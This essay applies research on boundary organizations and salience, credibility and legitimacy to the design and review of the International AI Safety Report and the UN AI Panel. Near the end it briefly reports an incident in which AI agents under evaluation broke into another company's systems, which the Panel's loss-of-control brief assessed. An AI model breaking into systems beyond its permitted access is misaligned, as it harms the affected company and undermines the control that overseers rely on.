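# Keeping international AI risk assessments scientifically credible and useful to governments

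## What boundary organizations are and what makes an assessment influential

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries gather the existing research on a problem, judge how strong it is, and explain the result to governments. The best known are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and others cover the ozone layer, biodiversity and fish stocks. In all of these assessments, scientists who write without regard to governments may answer questions that no ministry is asking and see the report go unused, but if governments control the text, readers may suspect that politics shaped the science and not believe it.

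Two such assessments now cover artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and it has appeared in two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It published its first report that July.

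International AI risk assessments have to satisfy both scientists and governments. People in environmental policy have long studied how to do this, and much of their research concerns boundary organizations, which work between science and government and answer to both.

### Drawing the line between science and politics

The "boundary" in "boundary organization" comes from sociology. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) took up a long dispute about what separates science from other intellectual activities. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton had pointed to the norms of scientific communities, such as disinterestedness and organized skepticism. By the early 1980s, many scholars thought all such criteria failed, because many unscientific activities met them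 and many working scientists did not.

Gieryn noticed that people separate science from non-science every day. School administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. So he studied how people draw this line, which he called boundary work. Scientists do boundary work when they attribute selected characteristics to science's methods, values or organization to mark some other activity as non-science. Doing so brings them authority, jobs, money and protection from political interference.

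Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science from his post at the Royal Institution in London. His rivals were the clergy and the engineers. The clergy claimed authority over natural events. The British government asked the Church for national days of prayer against a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866, and clergymen took credit when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one hospital and researchers would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran it. An appeal to practical results would hardly have worked against the engineers, who had steam engines and telegraphs to show and who many Britons believed had managed without scientific research. Gieryn concludes that scientists pick the description of science that suits the contest,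 so it can look empirical or theoretical, pure or applied.

The people involved in an assessment draw the line between scientific and political statements rather than discovering it, and they usually have a reason to draw it in a particular place. An author who declines to discuss a ban because that is "a matter for policymakers" is doing boundary work, and so is a delegate who calls an unwelcome sentence "political".

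### Guston's three conditions

When people can redraw the line between science and politics, both sides can abuse it. Earlier studies of American regulatory agencies by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, had found that some blurring of the two led to more productive policymaking than strict separation did, but no one could say how much blurring was too much. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) proposed in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* that the two sides negotiate the line continuously inside an organization built for the purpose. David Guston, a political scientist, set three conditions for such an organization.

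- It helps to produce things that both sides can use, each for its own ends. The literature calls these boundary objects. A patent is one: a researcher uses it to establish priority, and a politician uses it to measure whether research money was productive. An assessment report can work the same way.
- People from both sides take part in it, usually along with professionals who mediate between them.
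- It is accountable to both sides, through separate and distinct lines.

The condition on accountability is based on principal-agent theory, which studies delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who generally knows more about the work and can do some of it unobserved, so the principal uses incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, and Guston expected it to stay balanced because it needs the approval of both.

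Guston's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technical questions for the United States Congress. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board, and it had to produce studies that either party could use, which pushed it toward neutrality. But its two principals were political parties, which weakens the example because it shows accountability across a partisan divide more than between science and politics. Neutrality also did not save the office, which Congress abolished in 1995, mainly, on Guston's account, as a sacrifice to budget cutting.

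The Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution from vehicles, is a better test. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, which distrusted each other's research, each contributed about $3 million. The sponsors approved the board's members, but the board then acted independently. One committee chose the research and another reviewed it, and the institute published the reviewers' critique with the finished study. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993, it found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The institute was balanced, careful and trusted, but its work was still of limited use to its sponsors.

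At the same workshop Clark Miller, who studied the scientific advisory body of the UN climate convention, objected that the model assumes two fairly uniform worlds, "science" and "politics", with a gap between them. The members of the body he studied were government representatives with relevant expertise. They spent much of their time on questions such as how countries should count their greenhouse gas emissions, where the choice of what to measure is partly technical and partly a matter of values. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* raises a related doubt about applying the concept to global bodies at all. The objection applies to the UN Panel, where "government" means nearly two hundred governments that want different things. The definition is still usable, but "accountable to governments" is incomplete without specifying which governments, and by what procedure.

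### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Guston's conditions describe how an organization is built, but they do not explain why some assessments change decisions and others go unused. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), written by a group based largely at Harvard, develops the most widely used explanation from a deliberately simple picture.

Suppose a scientist supplies information to a decision-maker in a different institution. What interests the scientist may not help the decision-maker. The information is salient if it answers decision-makers' questions in time for them to use it. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision-maker has to choose whom to believe, so credibility also matters. Information is credible if its users believe that the science is sound. A second decision-maker, perhaps from another country, may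 want to know who framed the problem and whose concerns the experts considered. The process has legitimacy if those affected believe that it was fair and took account of their views and interests.

The central finding is that information influences decisions only if several audiences find it sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. Strength in one of these qualities does not make up for weakness in another. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. The IPCC's founders put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, but faced problems with legitimacy when participants from developing countries asked why so few of their own scientists were involved. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues,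 2003) restated the finding in the form that later writers usually cite: efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise salience, credibility and legitimacy together.

All three are judgements on which people differ. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the High Plains Aquifer, which farmers across the American Great Plains pump for irrigation. State officials find a survey of the aquifer credible because the state employs the best geologists and had the work peer-reviewed. A landowner may find it not credible because those geologists do not know the conditions on their land. Few users can check the science themselves, so they rely on proxies: who took part, which organization ran the process, and whether interests seemed to have decided the result. A track record also helps. Drought forecasters can earn trust because their forecasts prove right or wrong within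 a season. Assessments of rare or future AI harms can seldom be tested so quickly, so their readers depend more on the proxies.

Strengthening one of the three attributes can weaken another. At the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, a crop research institute, scientists in conventional breeding programs had been wary of involving farmers because they could not then standardize their field trials. Their research remained credible to other scientists, but the new varieties were poorly suited to local conditions and lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. The farmers also did not regard the process as legitimate, because nobody had consulted them. The same tension arises whenever officials help set an assessment's questions, since their involvement improves the questions but gives outsiders more reason to suspect the answers.

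Usefulness, credibility and fairness can also reinforce each other, as they did at the Pacific ENSO Applications Center. ENSO is the El Niño/Southern Oscillation, the climate cycle that brings drought to some Pacific islands and floods to others. Government agencies and universities founded the center in 1994 to produce forecasts for Hawaii, Guam, Samoa and Micronesia. Local water managers told the modelers what they needed to know and supplied rainfall and streamflow records. The modelers could then predict how rainfall changes would differ between two sides of an island. The managers found these forecasts more useful, and also more believable because they drew on the managers' own data about places they knew. They considered the process fair because they took part in it.

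So participation reduced credibility with the breeders and increased it in the Pacific. The difference most likely depends on whether participants could influence the findings or only the questions. In a similar project in southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose which policies a model of the aquifer should test, such as a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat, while the scientists kept control of the research and its peer review.

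### How good the evidence is

The 2002 paper combines a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and original research on Great Plains water management, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding, and North Atlantic fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that the 2003 paper draws on more than 30 case studies.

The comparisons between similar places are the most persuasive parts. Nebraska had intermediaries who brought farmers, modelers and officials together, and it got usable models. Several Texas water districts lacked close ties to university and federal scientists. By the late 1990s they were ready to restrict pumping but had no credible analysis to convince their voters. Southern Africa had no real counterpart to the Pacific center, and forecasts there often reached farmers late and in a form they could not interpret.

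These comparisons have limits. Farmers in southern Africa may also have lacked the means to act on even a good forecast, so the failure there cannot be attributed entirely to the missing organization. The breeding project was too new to judge. The same researchers decided which cases were effective and which had the three attributes, which could have biased them toward finding a link. In the Nebraska and Pacific cases, the clearest successes, users proposed questions and contributed data, but nobody asked them to approve the wording of a scientific text. For AI assessments, the research therefore gives good grounds for involving governments early but much less guidance on whether they should have a say over the final wording.

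### What the research recommends

Of the four practices that recur in this work, two-way communication, repeated over time, has the broadest support. *Boundary spanning at the science–policy interface* (Bednarek, Wyborn and colleagues, 2018), written by practitioners with experience in 11 countries, distinguishes it sharply from science communication, in which researchers finish their work and then package it for an audience. In these practitioners' work, the exchange begins before the research and helps decide what the research is about. They also distinguish it from advocacy, because an intermediary offers several options without pushing one and is open about the values involved, including the intermediary's own. Their evidence is their own experience, and people tend to see their own profession as necessary. Still, their point about timing matches the Nebraska collaboration, which began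 in the 1970s and was still going three decades later. *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues, 2015) proposes repetition as a fourth attribute alongside the other three.

Translation means putting findings into terms that decision-makers can use. El Niño forecasters, for example, work in probabilities, but a farmer has to decide whether to plant. At regular meetings in the Pacific, users learned how to read probabilistic forecasts, and modelers learned which formats users found helpful.

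Mediation deals with conflicts of interest as well as misunderstandings. A mediator whom both sides trust negotiates what each will contribute and what each will stay out of. Cash and colleagues describe the result as a selectively permeable boundary, which lets users' questions through but keeps out political pressure on the analysis. They found that the best mediators had often worked on both sides, like the hydrologist who became a water manager.

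The remaining practice is to settle in advance who decides what. In the Nebraska project, state law, district regulations and university contracts fixed each party's role. The county extension agent, who carried information between the university and the farms, answered to both an elected local committee and an academic department, and could not ignore either. Clark, Tomich and colleagues came to a similar view in *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (2010) after studying natural resource programs in international agricultural research, where participation, governance and the use of boundary objects were especially important.

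### The objection that the framework is too vague

Salience, credibility and legitimacy have become standard terms in the study of science advice, often with "relevance" in place of salience. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, object that the concepts are hazy and have various meanings, which is a serious fault in criteria for evaluating real institutions. An example from the 2002 paper supports their objection. Inshore fishermen in Newfoundland rejected official estimates of the cod stock that left out their own falling catches. Cash and colleagues treat this mainly as a complaint about legitimacy, since the process ignored a group with a stake in it, but it was just as much a complaint about credibility, since the data were incomplete.

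The link between the three attributes and influence is also weakly tested. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe" and said it was not a formal test. The 2002 paper presents its institutional mechanisms as hypotheses and states that it has no formula for balancing the three attributes. The reasoning also risks being circular, because an assessment can be judged salient just because governments used it, or judged to have lacked something just because they ignored it. Hansson and Polk (2018), in *Assessing the impact of transdisciplinary research*, applied the concepts to research that academics carry out jointly with outside partners. They found the concepts helpful for framing a discussion but inadequate for evaluating impact.

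Some researchers doubt that credibility, salience and legitimacy are the right criteria. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* reports more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management, and argues that the three terms reflect how scientists see assessments. Based on the interviews, it proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Part of this disagreement is about labels, since Cash and colleagues count timing and applicability under salience, and accessibility is close to what they call translation. The new list also leaves out legitimacy, which may reflect the sector. International panels constantly have to consider whether an assessment was fair to other countries, which a city water utility seldom has to do.

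The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that the attributes are judgements by particular audiences, so asking whether a report is credible means asking who finds it credible. A survey could find out, for example, whether machine-learning researchers who took no part in a report accept its account of the evidence. To avoid circularity, an evaluator can record who chose the questions and who could change the text before looking at whether anyone used the report. The framework's central claim, that all three attributes are necessary, can then be tested. A clear case of governments acting on an assessment that they considered unfair, or that few of them believed, would count against it. These replies deal with vagueness better than with the shortage of tests, and the framework is safest as a guide to what can go wrong.

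### Questions to ask of any assessment

*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses the framework in a similar way, to study how the design of expert committees affects the quality, relevance and legitimacy of their advice. The table below restates the framework's attributes as questions about an international assessment. Influence has its own row so that readers don't infer it from the other answers.

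| Attribute | Question | Where to look for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | Did officials with real decisions to make help choose the questions? | Terms of reference, records of early meetings |
| Salience | Did the report come out before those decisions? | Publication dates set against the dates of laws and negotiations |
| Credibility | Do experts who took no part accept its account of the evidence? | Independent reviews, surveys, published criticism |
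| Credibility | Who could change a finding, and on what grounds? | Rules on final authority, review comments and the replies to them |
| Legitimacy | Who selected the authors, and which countries or fields are missing? | Nomination rules, author lists |
| Legitimacy | Did people who objected get a reasoned answer? | Responses to comments, statements of dissent |
| Influence | Did anyone decide differently because of the report? | Policy documents, interviews with the officials concerned |

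Audiences will differ in how they judge an assessment's salience, credibility and legitimacy, and a government that funds the assessment may be a poor judge of how it looks to governments that do not. The three qualities will also conflict. A rule that lets governments comment on drafts makes the report more likely to be seen as salient and legitimate, but its effect on credibility depends mostly on whether the authors are free to reject the comments.

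## How the two international AI assessments are written and reviewed

Governments can comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but its writers can reject the comments. The UN Panel's account of how it wrote its first report doesn't mention a round of government comments. Scientists decide the final text of both reports, whereas in the IPCC government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers. The Safety Report was requested by summit countries, while the UN Panel was created by the General Assembly, and governments have their main chances to influence them at different stages.

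### The Safety Report's mandate and rules

The leaders who met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks. On 1 February 2024, Britain, which had hosted the summit, published rules for the work. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains general principles and a set of procedures that applied only to the first report.

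Under the principles, a report summarizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It should make clear where experts agree, and explain where and why they do not. Contributors have to be open about their interests. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed, but only if it is of high quality. The process should be public, except where governments need to protect confidential or classified information.

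Under the procedures, the Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Governments take part through their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, which had a seat for each country at the summit and one for the UN. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice during the work on a report, with the Chair presiding. If members disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and the Chair decides if they find none. Members then see a near-final version and can have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot remove text.

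With one person in charge, readers know who is responsible for the text, and no delegation can hold up publication. But the Chair also picks the writers, runs the meetings where governments comment, and decides which comments to accept. Publishing the comments and replies would have let outsiders check how the Chair used this authority, but the rules did not require it.

The secretariat has more influence than its administrative title suggests. Under the 2024 procedures, it helps to recruit writers, sets up the Expert Advisory Panel with the governments concerned, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on making the report suitable for policy readers. It has no authority over the wording, but by collating comments it can affect which ones get attention. For the 2026 edition, nine staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,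 shared this work with five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British state also owns the report's copyright.

### Who wrote and reviewed the 2026 edition

The second full edition took about a year, from the start of planning in February 2025 to publication in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a team of more than 30 writers, led by the Chair, two lead writers and the chapter heads. Including reviewers and advisers, over 100 experts contributed.

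Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organizations. The senior advisers held a wide range of views. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a frequent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which make products that the report assesses.

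Government nominees read the same draft as the companies and campaign groups, and they gave only technical feedback. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate", so officials could point out errors and gaps but could not insist on changes.

It is less clear who would have prevailed in a dispute inside the team. The 2024 procedures gave the Chair the final decision on wording. In the 2026 edition the Chair still has "ultimate responsibility", but the writers, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The two statements conflict only if the Chair and the writers disagree. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any other contributor or the governments that supported it, so nobody has formally endorsed every sentence.

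### A narrower scope

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental impact of AI. The 2026 edition leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. These risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

Bengio gives two reasons for the change, which he says followed extensive consultation. Careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report avoids repeating the work of other bodies, including the UN Panel. The new edition also uses scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers deal with the uncertainty.

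The Safety Report's focus on emerging risks makes it more relevant to some governments than to others. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Little of that falls under emerging risks. The narrow focus would be hard to defend to such countries if the Safety Report were the only international assessment, but the UN Panel has a much broader mandate.

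Timing also affects salience. The original plan was for a first version in the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one in the fourth, but the full edition came out in January 2025. Both full editions appeared shortly before or around a summit, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later, when ministers were already preparing to discuss AI. A yearly report still goes out of date quickly. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a human about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The team published shorter Key Updates in late 2025 to cover the gap between editions.

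### The missing American nominee

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The list includes China but not the United States, which had a seat under the 2024 rules because it attended the Bletchley summit. The list gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the United States declined to nominate anyone, withdrew a nominee, or was absent for some other reason.

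Many American experts still took part. The writers and advisers included people from Stanford, Princeton, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several American AI companies reviewed the draft. The report therefore probably lost little scientific knowledge through the US government's absence. But officials from the country with the most AI computing power had no formal part in the review, so they have less reason to regard the report as partly theirs.

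### The UN Panel's mandate

The UN Panel took longer to set up. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel in 2024, and that September member states agreed to create one as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on international cooperation over digital technology. Negotiations on the details began in January 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows that delegates had gone through the first draft of the resolution several times by mid-May. The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August.

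The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report based on existing research about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may also issue thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

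The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The UN Panel presents its report there, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Scientists are meant to describe the evidence in the Panel, and governments are meant to discuss what to do about it in the Dialogue.

The General Assembly confined both bodies to the non-military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore leaves autonomous weapons and other military applications out of its July 2026 report, along with the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military. That line is difficult to apply, because the same AI model might help a state's weapons program or a terrorist group, and only the latter is within the mandate. The exclusion also differs from the boundary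 work that Gieryn described, because governments ruled out military AI without claiming that it was unscientific, and the Panel has to explain the gap to its readers.

A dispute over how close governments should be to the scientists lay behind the short text. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Those countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel, through which they could give guidance on its administration and governance. They also wanted governments to have a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was much wider agreement on keeping technology companies from influencing the experts.

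Developing countries were mainly concerned with the Panel's legitimacy, while richer countries were mainly concerned with its credibility. The resolution mostly follows the richer countries' preference, but it also requires geographical balance and "due consideration" of governments' nominees.

### Choosing the members

The Secretary-General held an open call for candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Newsday reported that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 candidates to the General Assembly.

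The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer, and no UN staff. The final list has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.

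The Safety Report's writers are less varied than the UN Panel's members. The report's Chair appoints them without an open call, and most of those who wrote the 2026 edition work at institutions in North America or Europe. The Chair can choose people who know a particular subject in depth, such as biological misuse or the testing of AI agents. The UN Panel's 40 members have to cover everything from chip supply to child safety, so fewer of them can specialize in any one risk. But governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are more likely to find experts from their own regions among the people who decide what the Panel's report contains.

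### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Most US allies voted in favor, as did China and Russia.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) and Newsday report the American representative's reasons. She said the Panel and the Global Dialogue overreached the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology central to economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that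 authoritarian governments might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

The resolution does not let the UN Panel set rules or even recommend them, so it gives little reason to fear regulation. An American official could reply that an influential scientific report helps create pressure for rules, and the General Assembly did link the Panel to a forum on governance. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the UN disclosed the general criteria and the number of applicants, but states voted on all 40 names together.

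Ukraine's abstention shows the problem with a single list, because the country could not vote against one member and for the other 39. Its representative supported the creation of the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. The representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

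The Panel had not yet met, so governments could judge it only by indirect signs such as who was on it and who had set it up. Supporters also expected the Panel to earn their trust. The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, said it had always wanted members to be selected transparently, inclusively and on merit. The United Kingdom voted in favor but urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

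### Four months to the first report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They had to present a report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the three months after their first meeting, they met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings.

UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the co-chairs' session with the General Assembly on 19 June, describes the Panel's work most fully. Members divided into seven working groups, on subjects such as the science of AI, its economic effects, security, and human rights. They ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. Every member could read the other groups'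 drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly.

In April the members met in Madrid, where they settled the structure of the report and formed a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group made urgent editorial decisions and held weekly meetings that any other member could attend. By then most members had two or three meetings a week, on top of their normal jobs.

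They also had to decide what to do if someone rejected a conclusion so strongly that it might hold up the whole report. They chose a final sign-off, in which each member could read the complete text and accept or refuse it, and any refusal would be recorded at the end of the report. Nobody refused. This procedure prevents one member from vetoing what most of the others believe, so the published report claims only a broad consensus.

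Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had had roughly a month to argue out their differences, and Bengio said there had not been enough time for a comprehensive report, which is why they called theirs "preliminary." The report's description of the process doesn't mention outside peer review, though it includes a commitment to consult external experts more widely later. The Safety Report's writers had a year, and their work went through two rounds of review, first by specialists and then by governments, companies and civil society. On this evidence, the Safety Report had the more thorough review, which counts in favor of its credibility, whatever the relative standing of the scientists involved.

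### Who can influence the UN Panel's text

The UN has taken several steps to protect members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from outside pressure. Members have the legal status of experts on mission and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The Panel alone is responsible for the July report, which does not represent the views of the United Nations. In the FAQ, the Panel states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

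Three people from the United Nations University, a UN research body, helped the Panel's members draft and edit the report. They answered to the Panel on the report's content and language, and to their university on administrative matters. This arrangement has two separate lines of accountability, as in Guston's model, and keeps the drafting staff from taking instructions on substance from UN officials. The separation is incomplete because the staff also had to share their work with the secretariat, which included nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. The published rule about who answers to whom covers only the drafting staff.

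According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide administrative and logistical help but stay out of decisions about content or working methods. He explains that UN agencies often compete for mandates and money, and might favor findings that strengthened their own role. Governments were also unwilling to let the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on many agencies. The secretariat's staff do come from several agencies, but that office coordinates them. The Panel says the secretariat provides administrative support, and substantive support when members ask for it, but does not direct the scientific work.

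The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Three governments and a private foundation contributed to the first report. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to fund more in-person meetings, after the Madrid meeting proved very productive.

Governments had no formal role between appointing the members and receiving the report. At the June briefing they could ask questions and propose topics, but the text was almost finished. South Korea's representative said that the co-chairs had shared only "the skeletons" and asked to see the report before the Global Dialogue. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Governments' limited role protected the report from political editing but left officials little time to absorb the findings before discussing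 them.

### The missing rules of procedure

Oweke points out that the resolution did not establish how the UN Panel should make its rules. In the IPCC and the equivalent body for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and approved, and the roles of experts. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text and left the panel's leaders to work out the rest.

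The Panel's members invented the sign-off procedure and the editorial group while they were writing. Both may have been good solutions, but outsiders can't judge a procedure without knowing what it is, and the Panel does not appear to have published a set of rules by early December 2026. At the June briefing, the United Kingdom asked again whether the methodology would be public and how panelists and non-panelists had divided the drafting. The European Union asked how the Panel settles scientific disagreements and manages conflicts of interest. Bengio and Ressa answered some of these questions in person, and the July report and the FAQ contain short statements on independence. Neither document explains how the members select evidence, how large a majority a finding needs, or who checks a thematic brief before it is published.

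The Safety Report did better at the start, because its rules were public before its first version appeared. But those rules covered only the first report, and the British government intended to update them before later ones. The 2026 edition describes its review in a few paragraphs and does not mention the right to a dissenting footnote.

The UN Panel could write and publish its rules with little effort, because its members have already used a working method under pressure. Doing so would not give governments any control over the findings. The Panel could make the rules provisional and revise them after each report. This would address the main argument for waiting, which is that a new body should not fix its procedures before it has learned what works.

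### Thematic briefs and the 2027 report

Thematic briefs let the UN Panel respond to events between annual reports. The July report listed possible subjects, including AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. The first brief instead assessed an incident from the summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were gathering at the General Assembly.

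The timing made the brief highly prominent but may have reduced its credibility somewhat, since Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), claims that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also says that the brief separates what happened in the incident from what might happen with more capable systems, and does not predict a severe loss of control. The claim about safeguarding may be right, but readers have no published review procedure to help them judge how carefully anyone tested it.

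The later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary that the UN Innovation Network listed on 20 November, reports that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. Applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, though many AI systems still perform much worse in underrepresented languages. China had urged the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and many developing countries repeated the request in June. The Panel's members were free to ignore these requests, so the brief's topic suggests that governments can influence what the Panel studies without controlling its conclusions.

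The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. It will be the first report with close to a full year of preparation. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. Governments cannot alter the Panel's reports, but their power to end the Panel could make its members more attentive to what governments need, or more cautious about what they publish.

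| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who commissioned it | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI (since 2026) | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who picks the experts | The Chair | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who drafts | More than 30 writers under the Chair | The members, in seven working groups, with three drafting staff |
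| Who comments on drafts | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | The members themselves; wider consultation promised |
| Who has the last word | The Chair, with the writers sharing "full discretion" in 2026 | The members, with no individual veto |
| Who provides money and staff | The British government and Mila staff the secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
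| How often it publishes | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with Key Updates in late 2025 | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Formal government support | Nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN in 2026 | 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| Published procedures | Yes, for the first report | Apparently none by early December 2026 |

### How separate the two assessments are

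Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel's July report cites that edition as evidence. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act early on AI risks with weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

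Some overlap helps the two groups use the same terms and avoid duplication, which the United Kingdom raised as a concern in June. But because of the overlap, agreement between the two reports should not be treated as two independent confirmations of a finding, and criticism of Bengio, fair or not, could damage both assessments at once. More separate leadership would reduce that risk and make any agreement between the reports more informative.

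The two assessments overlap despite the Safety Report's new, narrower scope. The Safety Report limited itself to frontier risks partly because the UN Panel would cover broader concerns. Seven months later, the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, which has its own section in the Safety Report. Governments now have two international sources on how serious that risk is, and each went through a different kind of review.

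Both bodies also lack political support from the American government. By the UN Panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. China has a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel and voted for the UN Panel. The United States had no listed nominee for the 2026 Safety Report and opposed the UN Panel's appointment, so neither assessment can count on the attention of the government with the most direct authority over the companies concerned.

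## The case for letting governments approve the text

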